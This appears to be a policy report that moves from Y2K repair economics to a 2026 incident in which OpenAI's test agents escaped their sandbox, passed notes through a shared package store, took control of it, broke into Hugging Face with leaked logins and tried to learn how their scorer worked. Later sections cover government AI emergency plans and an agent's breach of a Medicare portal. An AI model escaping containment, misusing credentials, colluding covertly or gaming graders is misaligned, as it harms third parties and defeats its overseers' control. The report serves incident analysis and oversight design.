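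Correcting a single date is easy. A programmer can expand the year to four digits or use "windowing", where the program might read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Windowing is quicker, but the program will fail again when dates pass the end of the window. Most of the cost was in finding the dates and testing the corrections. The railroad Union Pacific had 12 million lines of code to convert and expected the job to take 200,000 hours (Brown and Campbell, 1999, *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department report). Testing could account for half the cost, and some experts found that 5% to 10% of software was still defective after programmers had fixed and checked it.

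GAO told agencies to begin with an inventory of their systems, because no federal agency had a complete one. Agencies were then to sort the systems by importance. They had to repair or replace those their main work depended on, should do the same for other important ones, and could leave marginal ones until later. After correcting a program, they were to test it alone, then with related programs, and finally with live data. They also needed contingency plans in case a repair failed or another organization sent them bad data.

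The government started late. By August 1997, only half of the 24 largest departments and agencies had finished assessing their systems. But GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) reports that the share of their critical systems that were ready rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. The contingency plans also helped. When a ground station for spy satellites failed on New Year's Day, the Defense Department met its most urgent needs with backup procedures until the station was fully working again on January 3.

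### What the repairs cost

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collects most of the estimates in this table. The lowest worldwide figure is Koskinen's.

| Source of the estimate | Area covered | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | 8.3 |
| Commerce Department | United States | about 100 |
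| International Data Corporation (IDC) | United States | 134 |
| Gartner Group | United States | 150 to 225 |
| Koskinen | World | 200 |
| IDC | World | 320 |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | 500 |

These figures are rough, partly because many organizations replaced old computers they would have replaced within a few years anyway. Brown and Campbell were confident only that the American total was at least $50 billion and unlikely to exceed $150 billion. Federal costs are better known, and they grew as the work went on. The government's early estimate was $2.3 billion, according to GAO.

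### What made institutions pay

A manager in charge of a payroll system in 1998 had almost no chance of leaving the job before anything went wrong, compared with 96% for the official in the worked example. The fixed date removed most of the budget-cycle problem, because postponing the repair for a year or two would not pass it on to a successor. Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency money in October 1998, more than a year before the deadline. The Treasury Department told GAO that some of its critical systems would not have been ready without this money and the freedom to move other funds.

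Responsibility for the repairs was also clearer than usual. In February 1998, President Clinton made each agency's head responsible for its repairs and created a council under Koskinen to coordinate them. GAO told agencies to appoint a program manager, and in 1999 the White House budget office chose a lead agency for each of 43 important programs, such as Medicare and food stamps. A House subcommittee graded agencies on their progress, and the Energy Department said the grades got senior managers' attention. The Agriculture Department's chief information officer said in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000) that managers would be held accountable if programs stopped. The Transportation Secretary was also explicitly responsible for the GPS backup, but had neither the money for it nor a date on which failure would become obvious.

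Information about which products would fail was a public good, and companies were slow to share it. They worried that working with competitors would break antitrust law and that customers would sue them over statements about their products. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which Clinton signed in October 1998, limited companies' liability for statements made in good faith and eased some antitrust concerns. Several large phone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones.

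Disclosure rules and lawsuits dealt with unpriced risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reminded listed companies that the rules against misleading investors covered Y2K. Brown and Campbell argue that a company left to itself would have compared the cost of repairs only with its own expected loss. Larger companies spent more because they knew that any failure would be widely publicized. Lawsuits could also make a company pay for harm to its customers, which most Texas power companies did not expect to do. A second law, the Y2K Act of July 1999, reduced that pressure somewhat by discouraging frivolous suits and encouraging companies to fix problems before going to court.

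In finance, bank examiners checked the repairs, and the SEC took action against brokers that failed to report their readiness. Banks spent more than $9 billion on the problem. Small chemical producers had no regulator with a comparable role, according to the Senate committee. Yet 4% of the small and medium-sized chemical firms in a Texas A&M University survey saw some potential for a catastrophe at their plants in the worst case.

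The spending began before the government measures, so they can't explain why it started. By IDC's yearly estimates, which leave out legal fees and embedded chips, American organizations had spent $47 billion of an eventual $114 billion by the end of 1997, before Clinton created the council or signed either law. The total had reached $79 billion, or 70%, by the end of 1998, before the 1999 law could have had much effect. Large companies probably began mainly because they expected their own payrolls and billing systems to fail. Federal pressure may have mattered more for the agencies and for companies that were behind.

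This also makes Y2K an imperfect comparison with the bridge or the Texas grid. A bank with faulty interest calculations was almost certain to have a failure and would bear much of the loss itself. Only a chain of failures across the whole economy was a tail risk. Y2K is therefore good evidence that institutions will pay to prevent a loss of their own when it is likely and its date is known, but weaker evidence about what would make them pay to prevent a rare one.

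### Was most of the money wasted?

The economist John Quiggin concludes in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that organizations should have repaired a few critical systems and otherwise used "fix on failure", which means waiting for something to break before repairing it. He points out that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and that repairs there covered only critical systems, yet Italy had no serious failures. Small businesses that had done little also reopened without much trouble. Many organizations, some of them poorly prepared, had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999, and nobody had reported the failure of a critical system.

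The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations to share information among governments, replies that late starters benefited from other people's work. Repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, but automated tools later cut this to a few pennies. Koskinen's favorite example was elevators, which engineers tested for about a year before concluding that they were safe. A country that started in 1999 could skip that work. Vendors also gave away many software corrections, and multinational companies repaired their offices abroad, so a country could receive repairs without appearing to spend much.

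Others did much of their work at the last minute, and the Senate committee thought that outsiders had underestimated the repairs made in the final two months of 1999. Many organizations postponed the problem by setting their computers' clocks back. Some failures never became public. On the international center's website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many in those countries. The committee's chairman told the Senate that some people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

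Defenders of the spending also argue that countries that spent less depended less on computers. As Quiggin says, this is plausible for Bulgaria but not for Italy. The Cooperation Center's own index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, still ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Having fewer computers can't explain that gap, though having simpler ones might.

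Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait too, if late starters could copy the solutions. Part of the answer is that somebody had to go first, and Koskinen says the largest banks needed years. But many smaller organizations could probably have waited.

The lack of critical failures in 1999 is weaker evidence than Quiggin suggests. He cites a forecast implying about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999, and infers that 2000 would also have had no critical failures. But zero in 1999 is statistically compatible with an expected number as high as three, which would imply about six in 2000. Organizations had also been repairing their most important systems first. Surveys found that more than 70% of companies had experienced some Y2K failure before the new year, almost always without the public noticing. The fault was therefore real, but these companies could fix many failures quickly, which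 supports Quiggin.

### The preparedness paradox

We would expect a quiet New Year both if the repairs had worked and if there had never been much danger, so it is almost no evidence for either. But people tend to take it as proof that there was no danger, so successful prevention can look like waste. This is called the preparedness paradox. Arthur (2000), in *The last word on Y2K*, tells a parable about a German town that hired expensive rat preventers before the year 1000. When no rats appeared, the town's leaders felt ashamed of the scare and complained to the preventers about the cost.

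The paradox explains how people can misjudge a defense that worked, but it isn't evidence that any particular defense did work. If the threat had never been real, a useless defense would also have been followed by a quiet outcome. Quiggin argues that incentives favored full repairs, because people who recommended them could credit them for any quiet outcome, while people who recommended waiting risked blame for any failure. Koskinen describes the same incentive when he says that an executive whose systems had failed could not have answered, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

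To settle the dispute, someone would have had to study systems that nobody repaired. Companies could have kept copies of their old programs, run them with the clock set to 2000, and recorded what failed and how long each failure took to fix. Quiggin would be right about most of the spending if most failures had taken a few hours to fix, while the defenders would be right if many had stopped payrolls for weeks or corrupted records without anyone noticing. The Los Angeles estimate gives the number of systems that would have stopped, but not how long they would have been down. Researchers could also have compared similar hospitals or banks in Italy and Australia, counting free corrections as repairs. Quiggin notes that no government carried out a serious evaluation.

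The little direct evidence about unrepaired systems suggests they caused a nuisance. By mid-February 2000, Medicare had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, most from healthcare providers that hadn't upgraded their software. Medicare returned the claims. Losing a whole billing system would have been a much bigger problem for a hospital, but hospitals were more likely to have repaired those systems.

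In hindsight, some of the money was clearly misdirected. In early 1999 experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail, but tests late that year put the figure at 0.001%. Nobody could have known this without testing, so the low figure doesn't show that the testing was a mistake. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that IDC estimated the waste at $70 billion worldwide, or about 22% of its $320 billion total. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission rejected that estimate because it relied on comparisons with countries less dependent on technology.

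American institutions were probably right to pay for the repairs, but they probably spent too much. The $100 billion that Americans spent was about 1% of the country's yearly output, so the repairs were worth their cost if they prevented losses equal to about four days of output. That seems likely if the alternative was to do nothing. But Quiggin's alternative was to repair only the critical systems. If that would have cost $40 billion, the other $60 billion had to prevent at least that much in additional losses to be worthwhile, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

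### Can psychology explain the neglect?

In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther trace poor preparation for disasters to six biases. People look only a short way ahead, forget past disasters, expect to escape harm, stick with what they already do, consider only some of the relevant facts, and copy one another.

The early history of Y2K fits this account. People who worked with computers had known about the fault since the 1980s, but politicians paid little attention until the late 1990s, when a cheap repair was no longer possible. As late as February 1999, the Senate committee complained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that corporate boards regarded it as a technical matter that didn't need executives' attention.

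But these biases were probably not enough on their own to cause neglect. The people who approved the later spending presumably had them too, and had no past Y2K disaster to remember. Even a short-sighted manager will act on a loss that is a year away, so the fixed date may have prompted spending once it was close enough for managers to care about. Companies probably also spent more because they copied each other. Brown and Campbell expected companies in industries with only a few large producers to find out what their rivals were doing about Y2K and match it.

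Comparing organizations within the United States is more informative than comparing Y2K with the bridge or the stockpile, because the organizations all faced the same date. The Senate committee's 1999 report found that large companies had generally acted, while 90% of doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized firms had not, because they were focused on more immediate concerns. A fixed date was not enough to make everyone pay for repairs. Doctors knew the date as well as bankers did, and there is no obvious reason to think they were more optimistic, but they had no bank examiners or shareholders asking about their computers.

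Some of the doctors may have chosen sensibly, since a small office can keep paper records for a week while someone fixes its computer. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that outside pressure made the difference, but it does show that a bias bankers and doctors share can't by itself explain why only the bankers paid. Meyer and Kunreuther advise planners to expect biases and design around them, for example by offering homeowners long-term loans that spread out the cost of protecting a house.

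## The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's staff had seen agents break the rules in late May, in late June and again a few days before the intrusion. OpenAI owned the test environment, so nobody outside the company had to approve or pay for a repair. It already used a monitoring system elsewhere that would probably have caught the agents.

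### What staff saw before the breach

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. Many sandboxes had no internet access. Agents sometimes needed software packages, so OpenAI let them download these from Artifactory, a package store on its own servers. Artifactory could reach the internet. Many agents shared one login for it, so they could read files that other agents had saved there.

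The dates in this table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 12 | One left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| May 26 | Some used Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw the message board and forbidden internet access |
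| June 26–27 | Some gained administrator control of Artifactory | A security tool raised an alert, and staff investigated but let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | Their heavy use crashed Artifactory | Responders found the takeover, shut the system down and began rebuilding it |
| July 7–8 | They got back online and started a new message board | OpenAI had just restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | They broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
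| July 19–20 | They took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests and discover the breach |

OpenAI hasn't said which team noticed the problem in May or whom that team told. Responders investigated the June alert and worked out that agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test didn't need to stop. When Artifactory crashed a week later, the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board, according to OpenAI, although at least two groups of their colleagues had seen it.

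The July repair therefore dealt with only part of the problem. Responders blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, removed the shared login from new jobs and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. Rebuilding the system also wiped the message board as a side effect. Within a day of the restart on July 7, agents were back on the internet. Maryland's 1980 repair of the Key Bridge's fender also dealt with only part of the problem.

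Accounts differ on what the agents were doing in May. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes internal testing of an unreleased model. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, concluded from a video of OpenAI's talk at a security conference that the May activity was part of a training run. OpenAI's technical report also says that the May activity occurred during training, and that the July intrusion happened during evaluations, which measure what a model can do.

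The difference matters because a model that is rewarded in training after using forbidden means becomes more likely to use them again. OpenAI found that agents probed off-limits systems more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the model that led the intrusion. That model had also trained while the message board existed, and rebuilding Artifactory did not change the behavior the model had learned.

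Agents had also been using other people's Hugging Face accounts since May. According to OpenAI's full report, an agent used a Hugging Face user's leaked login on May 13 to look for a file. The timeline in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter summary of the report, omits this and skips from May 12 to May 26. On May 26, other agents used leaked logins to set up pages on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July intrusion, but that activity was a sign, more than six weeks earlier, that agents stuck on a task would use strangers' credentials.

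### The intrusion and its discovery

Each ExploitGym task requires an agent to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers' agents get, and these agents rarely gave up.

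OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate with the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a small fraction of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

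OpenAI's technical report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours. In METR's account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the breach.

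The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They copied four private code repositories and some private data, along with passwords and keys for several internal systems. They also misused an account on one outside service and an application that a customer ran on another. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

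Fortune dates the agents' entry into Hugging Face's servers to July 9, but OpenAI dates it to July 11. Hugging Face's timeline, as summarized in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, begins on July 9 with the agents' escape from the sandbox, which may explain the discrepancy. The timeline records about 17,600 actions over five days, 7,677 of them on July 11.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using an AI system that screens its security logs. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on their own machines. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an emergency.

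On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an AI system it couldn't identify had attacked it. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI dates this contact to July 17, while Willison dates it to July 16. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't learn its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week afterward.

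OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the security tool. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two while responding to the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation, so the companies realized they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21.

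### A known defense that did not cover research

OpenAI ran the July evaluations without several safeguards that it used elsewhere. Its public products have filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, standing instructions for agents to stay within bounds, and a second model that can review risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI also monitored the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, for most of its employees' coding agents and many of its training runs.

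After the breach, OpenAI tested what several safeguards would have done. A model that reviews agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the records it checked. In preliminary experiments, ChatGPT's standard instructions and software made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

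There was a good reason to switch off some of these safeguards, since a test of how well a model can hack is useless if a filter blocks every hacking task. But that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, because it doesn't make the agents any less capable. Such a monitor would also have had plenty to detect. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), agents often wrote that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and most kept going.

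OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on coding agents rather than research. It had also tested the sandbox and expected it to hold. Texas power companies were similarly overconfident about their plants before the 2021 storm. Monitoring also takes computing power that researchers could use for something else.

The claim that monitoring would have given more than a day's warning may be too strong. OpenAI used lessons from the breach to improve its monitoring techniques, so the version it had in early July might have done worse. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff who understood much of what was happening on June 27 let the test continue.

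That decision may look worse now than it did then. The agents were taking a hacking test, so signs of hacking were no great surprise, and OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. The restart on July 7 is harder to defend because responders had just confirmed that agents had taken over a system they were supposed to use only for downloads, and a longer pause would mainly have delayed some test results. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have".

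### Near misses as unused information

Near misses, events that reveal a weakness without doing serious harm, are useful because they are much more common than disasters. Suppose that one in 50 cases of forbidden internet access leads to an attack on another company. If such cases rise from one a year to ten, the annual chance of at least one attack rises from 2% to about 18%. A developer that counts only attacks will most likely see none in either year and miss the increase, which counting near misses would reveal within months.

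AI developers have many near misses to count. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

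OpenAI had acted on earlier warning signs. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the company for pausing an internal deployment to build new safeguards. But in the summer of 2026, different groups of staff each had part of the evidence, and nobody combined it in time.

Other companies can't learn from near misses they never hear about. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. A day after the researchers published their findings in September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior.

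OpenAI published six cases under the new rules on September 16. By mid-October the total was 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one that it rated "critical", an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader marked some of the responses correct, which could have rewarded the behavior. In another case, on June 26, an agent paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers hadn't given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

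The 19 cases show that the breach was not an isolated lapse, since agents had been exceeding their permissions in other ways for months. OpenAI's technical report calls the circumstances of the breach "rare and unexpected", which is true only of their exact combination. The cases don't show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI decides which ones to publish and better monitoring will turn up more of them.

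### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

OpenAI concluded that the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident. It promised to combine its response procedures into one plan, with rules for when to escalate a problem, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on tools to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

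The 30-minute rule makes stopping a test the default. The June 27 alert was accurate, so the rule would have required staff to pause the test if they had classed the alert as severe. On July 19, the rule could have stopped the tests about two hours before the agents read OpenAI's secrets.

The best evidence that OpenAI changed its behavior is a costly pause in training. In an interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, chief executive Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that training of the upcoming Astra model had stopped for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. By October, the company also said it had blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and had extended its monitoring to all such work, which it had still described as a goal in August.

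Some of the published cases are consistent with faster detection. OpenAI took more than two months to discover the June 26 wallet payment, but it added an October 6 incident to its public list within ten days. One quickly reported case is weak evidence that detection has become faster in general. In the October incident, an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found, so the models used for checking can misbehave too.

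Most of the other evidence comes from OpenAI itself. METR's investigation covered the agents' behavior, not OpenAI's response or its planned repairs. The investigators spent six days on site and took no payment from OpenAI, apart from free use of its models. OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says these removals took out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has after a bridge collapse.

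### Which mechanisms fit a single company?

By early July another escape was fairly likely, because agents had reached the internet without permission several times in two months. The breach also did modest damage compared with a blackout or a bridge collapse. The case is therefore better evidence of how a company handles a likely failure of moderate size than of how it would handle a rare catastrophe. But a catastrophe might come with fewer warnings, so a company that misses repeated warnings has little reason to expect to handle a catastrophe better.

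Budget cycles explain little here, because the monitor already existed and the late-May warning came less than seven weeks before the breach, too short a time for funding to rise and fade. Time pressure may have mattered more than money. In September OpenAI said it didn't believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The pause in training resembles the burst of spending that follows other disasters, but it is too early to tell whether the effort will fade.

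Unpriced risk partly explains this case. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials because of someone else's test, and OpenAI had less reason to worry about those costs than about its own. But OpenAI's own secrets were at risk too, and the breach delayed its most important research. That should have been enough to justify extending a monitor it already had. OpenAI now faces legal costs as well. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and CyberScoop mentions a letter from 15 state attorneys general asking for more details.

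OpenAI needed nobody's permission to restart the tests on July 7, and in that sense a regulator was missing. Its report names two oversight bodies, an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. An outside inspector could have required monitoring of internal tests, much as bank examiners checked Y2K repairs. The breach has since prompted a bill on shutting down dangerous models. But OpenAI could have used its own monitor without a regulator requiring it.

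Diffuse ownership best fits the breach, even though one company owned everything. The researchers running the tests, the on-call security staff and the team that noticed the message board in May all depended on the sandbox, but OpenAI had not made clear who was responsible for dealing with agents that broke out of it. This differs from the ten-company example, where each company hopes the others will pay. OpenAI's teams had a common boss who could have quickly assigned the responsibility, but only after learning that it needed to be assigned.

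OpenAI's new response plan is supposed to establish who makes decisions. But OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and divided its duties among other groups. That could put responsibility closer to the people who run the models, or leave some duties with no one clearly responsible for them.

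## Government plans for an AI emergency

OpenAI's new response plan covers its own staff and systems. If an AI failure spread beyond the company that caused it, governments would need plans too. Many governments have a coordinating body or a national AI strategy, but far fewer have rehearsed a response. In 2025, RAND researchers found no clear rule for when an AI incident becomes an emergency.

### What a working plan contains

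*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. It uses the case to show that a government should work out in advance who would detect the copy, which agency would take charge, whom that agency would consult and what legal powers it would need.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides managing an incident into detection, verification, response and recovery, much as security teams do with an ordinary hack. Responders first contain the system by stopping it from operating freely. They must then remove the threat before restoring normal service, because a hidden copy of the system could otherwise start the incident again.

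Somebody also has to decide when an incident counts as an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' published safety frameworks had no common approach to escalation either. Detection relied on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, so a government might not hear about an incident until the developer chose to report it.

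A threshold is hard to set because, as Mengesha notes, false alarms make a warning system less credible and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up. Other fields have partly solved this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so countries don't have to negotiate what "serious" means during one. The International Health Regulations set time limits for countries to report dangerous outbreaks. AI incidents are harder to classify. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that escapes from its developer but fails to improve itself, and it isn't obvious whether that is an emergency or a security problem for the company to handle.

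The remaining parts of a plan are cheaper. Officials need the phone numbers of people at AI companies, cloud providers and foreign agencies who can act at night. Mengesha and colleagues cite a Chatham House finding that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, when they should have had them beforehand. Officials also need to practice using these contacts to find out whether they work. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran a multinational exercise, Polaris II, that tested how information and staff would move across borders in a disease outbreak.

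### How countries compare

The broadest comparison is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by Chinese institutions. A University of Cambridge researcher helped lead the project. The comparison covers 24 countries and uses public documents up to the end of August 2026. The table gives the share of countries with what the comparison calls "relatively stable arrangements" in the areas closest to emergency planning.

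| Area | Share of the 24 countries |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring AI risks | about two-thirds |
| A coordinating body or dedicated regulator | more than half |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | about 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | about a quarter |
| Controls on deploying AI systems | about a fifth |

A country could meet the study's standard for emergency response with only an emergency plan that covers AI, a rule for coordinating agencies and one exercise since 2024. Around 14 of the 24 countries did not meet it. The gap is wider for thresholds for declaring an emergency, since none of the study's 130 detailed indicators covers them.

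The World Internet Conference reports that the 13 high-income countries were, as a group, much better prepared than the eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones, which were about equal to each other. It did not publish overall scores or rank the countries. Some countries may be better prepared than they appear, because governments often keep emergency plans secret and the researchers counted only what they could find in public. The results may also overstate how prepared France, Germany and Italy are, because they get credit for a legal duty under EU law whether or not they have people ready to act on a report.

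Britain's emergency planning system is well developed but can still miss AI. In 2026 the government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and for the first time had a team challenge the results. But the country's main risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. The public risk register treats AI as a long-term influence on other dangers rather than as a possible sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues also found that no body was responsible for working out what the whole government would need in an AI emergency.

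The likelihood limit can exclude risks worth some spending. A disaster that would cost £10 trillion, with a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening each year, has an expected loss of £100 million a year. For AI, the two-year limit probably matters more, because some forecasts already put severe AI risks well above the 1-in-100,000 threshold.

Mengesha and colleagues count the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 among government efforts to update incident-response plans. Three months later, researchers at RAND were still arguing for a loss-of-control plan, and they offered a starting outline. The federal government has also issued a memorandum on agencies' responsibilities for AI, and in February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation began developing standards for AI agents. Standards may prevent some emergencies, but they don't establish who would manage one.

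China has separate rules for generative AI services, labels on AI-made content, human-like chatbots and AI agents. The chair's statement at the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai called for early warning and emergency response systems and for international mechanisms to manage a crisis. That month, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include promoting safe AI. The organization will need time before it can coordinate anything in an emergency.

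### Reporting laws

Governments can't respond to incidents they don't know about, so several have begun to require reports. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). For the smallest company covered, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, starting August 2, 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

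With a three-day deadline, a company may have to report before it knows much about what its model did, and an agency that receives many such reports may overlook the important one. But a disease outbreak or a hack can spread far in the 15 days a longer deadline allows. A brief early warning followed by a fuller report would avoid most of this conflict between speed and detail.

Mengesha and colleagues worry instead that each of these laws relies on an agency that can work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage. Without such an agency, the report is filed and nobody acts on it.

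### The Medicare breach

In September 2026, Australia had to deal with an AI incident without an AI reporting law. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

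| 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
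| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator find out | 92 |

The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed it had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The delays would have been the same for a more damaging breach that nobody had noticed.

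OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days. It found the breach during a retrospective review of what Information Age calls "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. If a reporting law had covered the breach and the clock had started on August 12, New York's deadline would have required a report by August 15 and California's by August 27. A report to either state would not automatically have reached Australia. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach.

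The Australian government's own delay is easier to fix. OpenAI wrote at 2:42 a.m. to an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day, which is reasonable for ordinary tips. The agency already had a security center that worked around the clock, but OpenAI evidently didn't use a direct line to it. An exercise in which someone sent a test message at night and timed the reply could have exposed the problem.

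The agency then spent several days checking a possible software flaw, as is normal. But the email also said that an AI model had found and used the flaw, which alone might have made national officials want to know at once. A rule requiring same-day reports to the national coordinator of any intrusion by an AI agent would have saved about a week, though it would also have sent the coordinator some trivial cases.

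Auditors had given a general warning two years earlier. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that they rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cybersecurity incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to ten recommendations, according to the national audit office, ANAO. In the audit report, 82% of federal government bodies said they had an incident response plan. The auditors were mostly concerned with keeping services running and recovering after a major attack, so they did not predict a slow reply to an email. Their findings do suggest that having a written plan is a poor measure of readiness.

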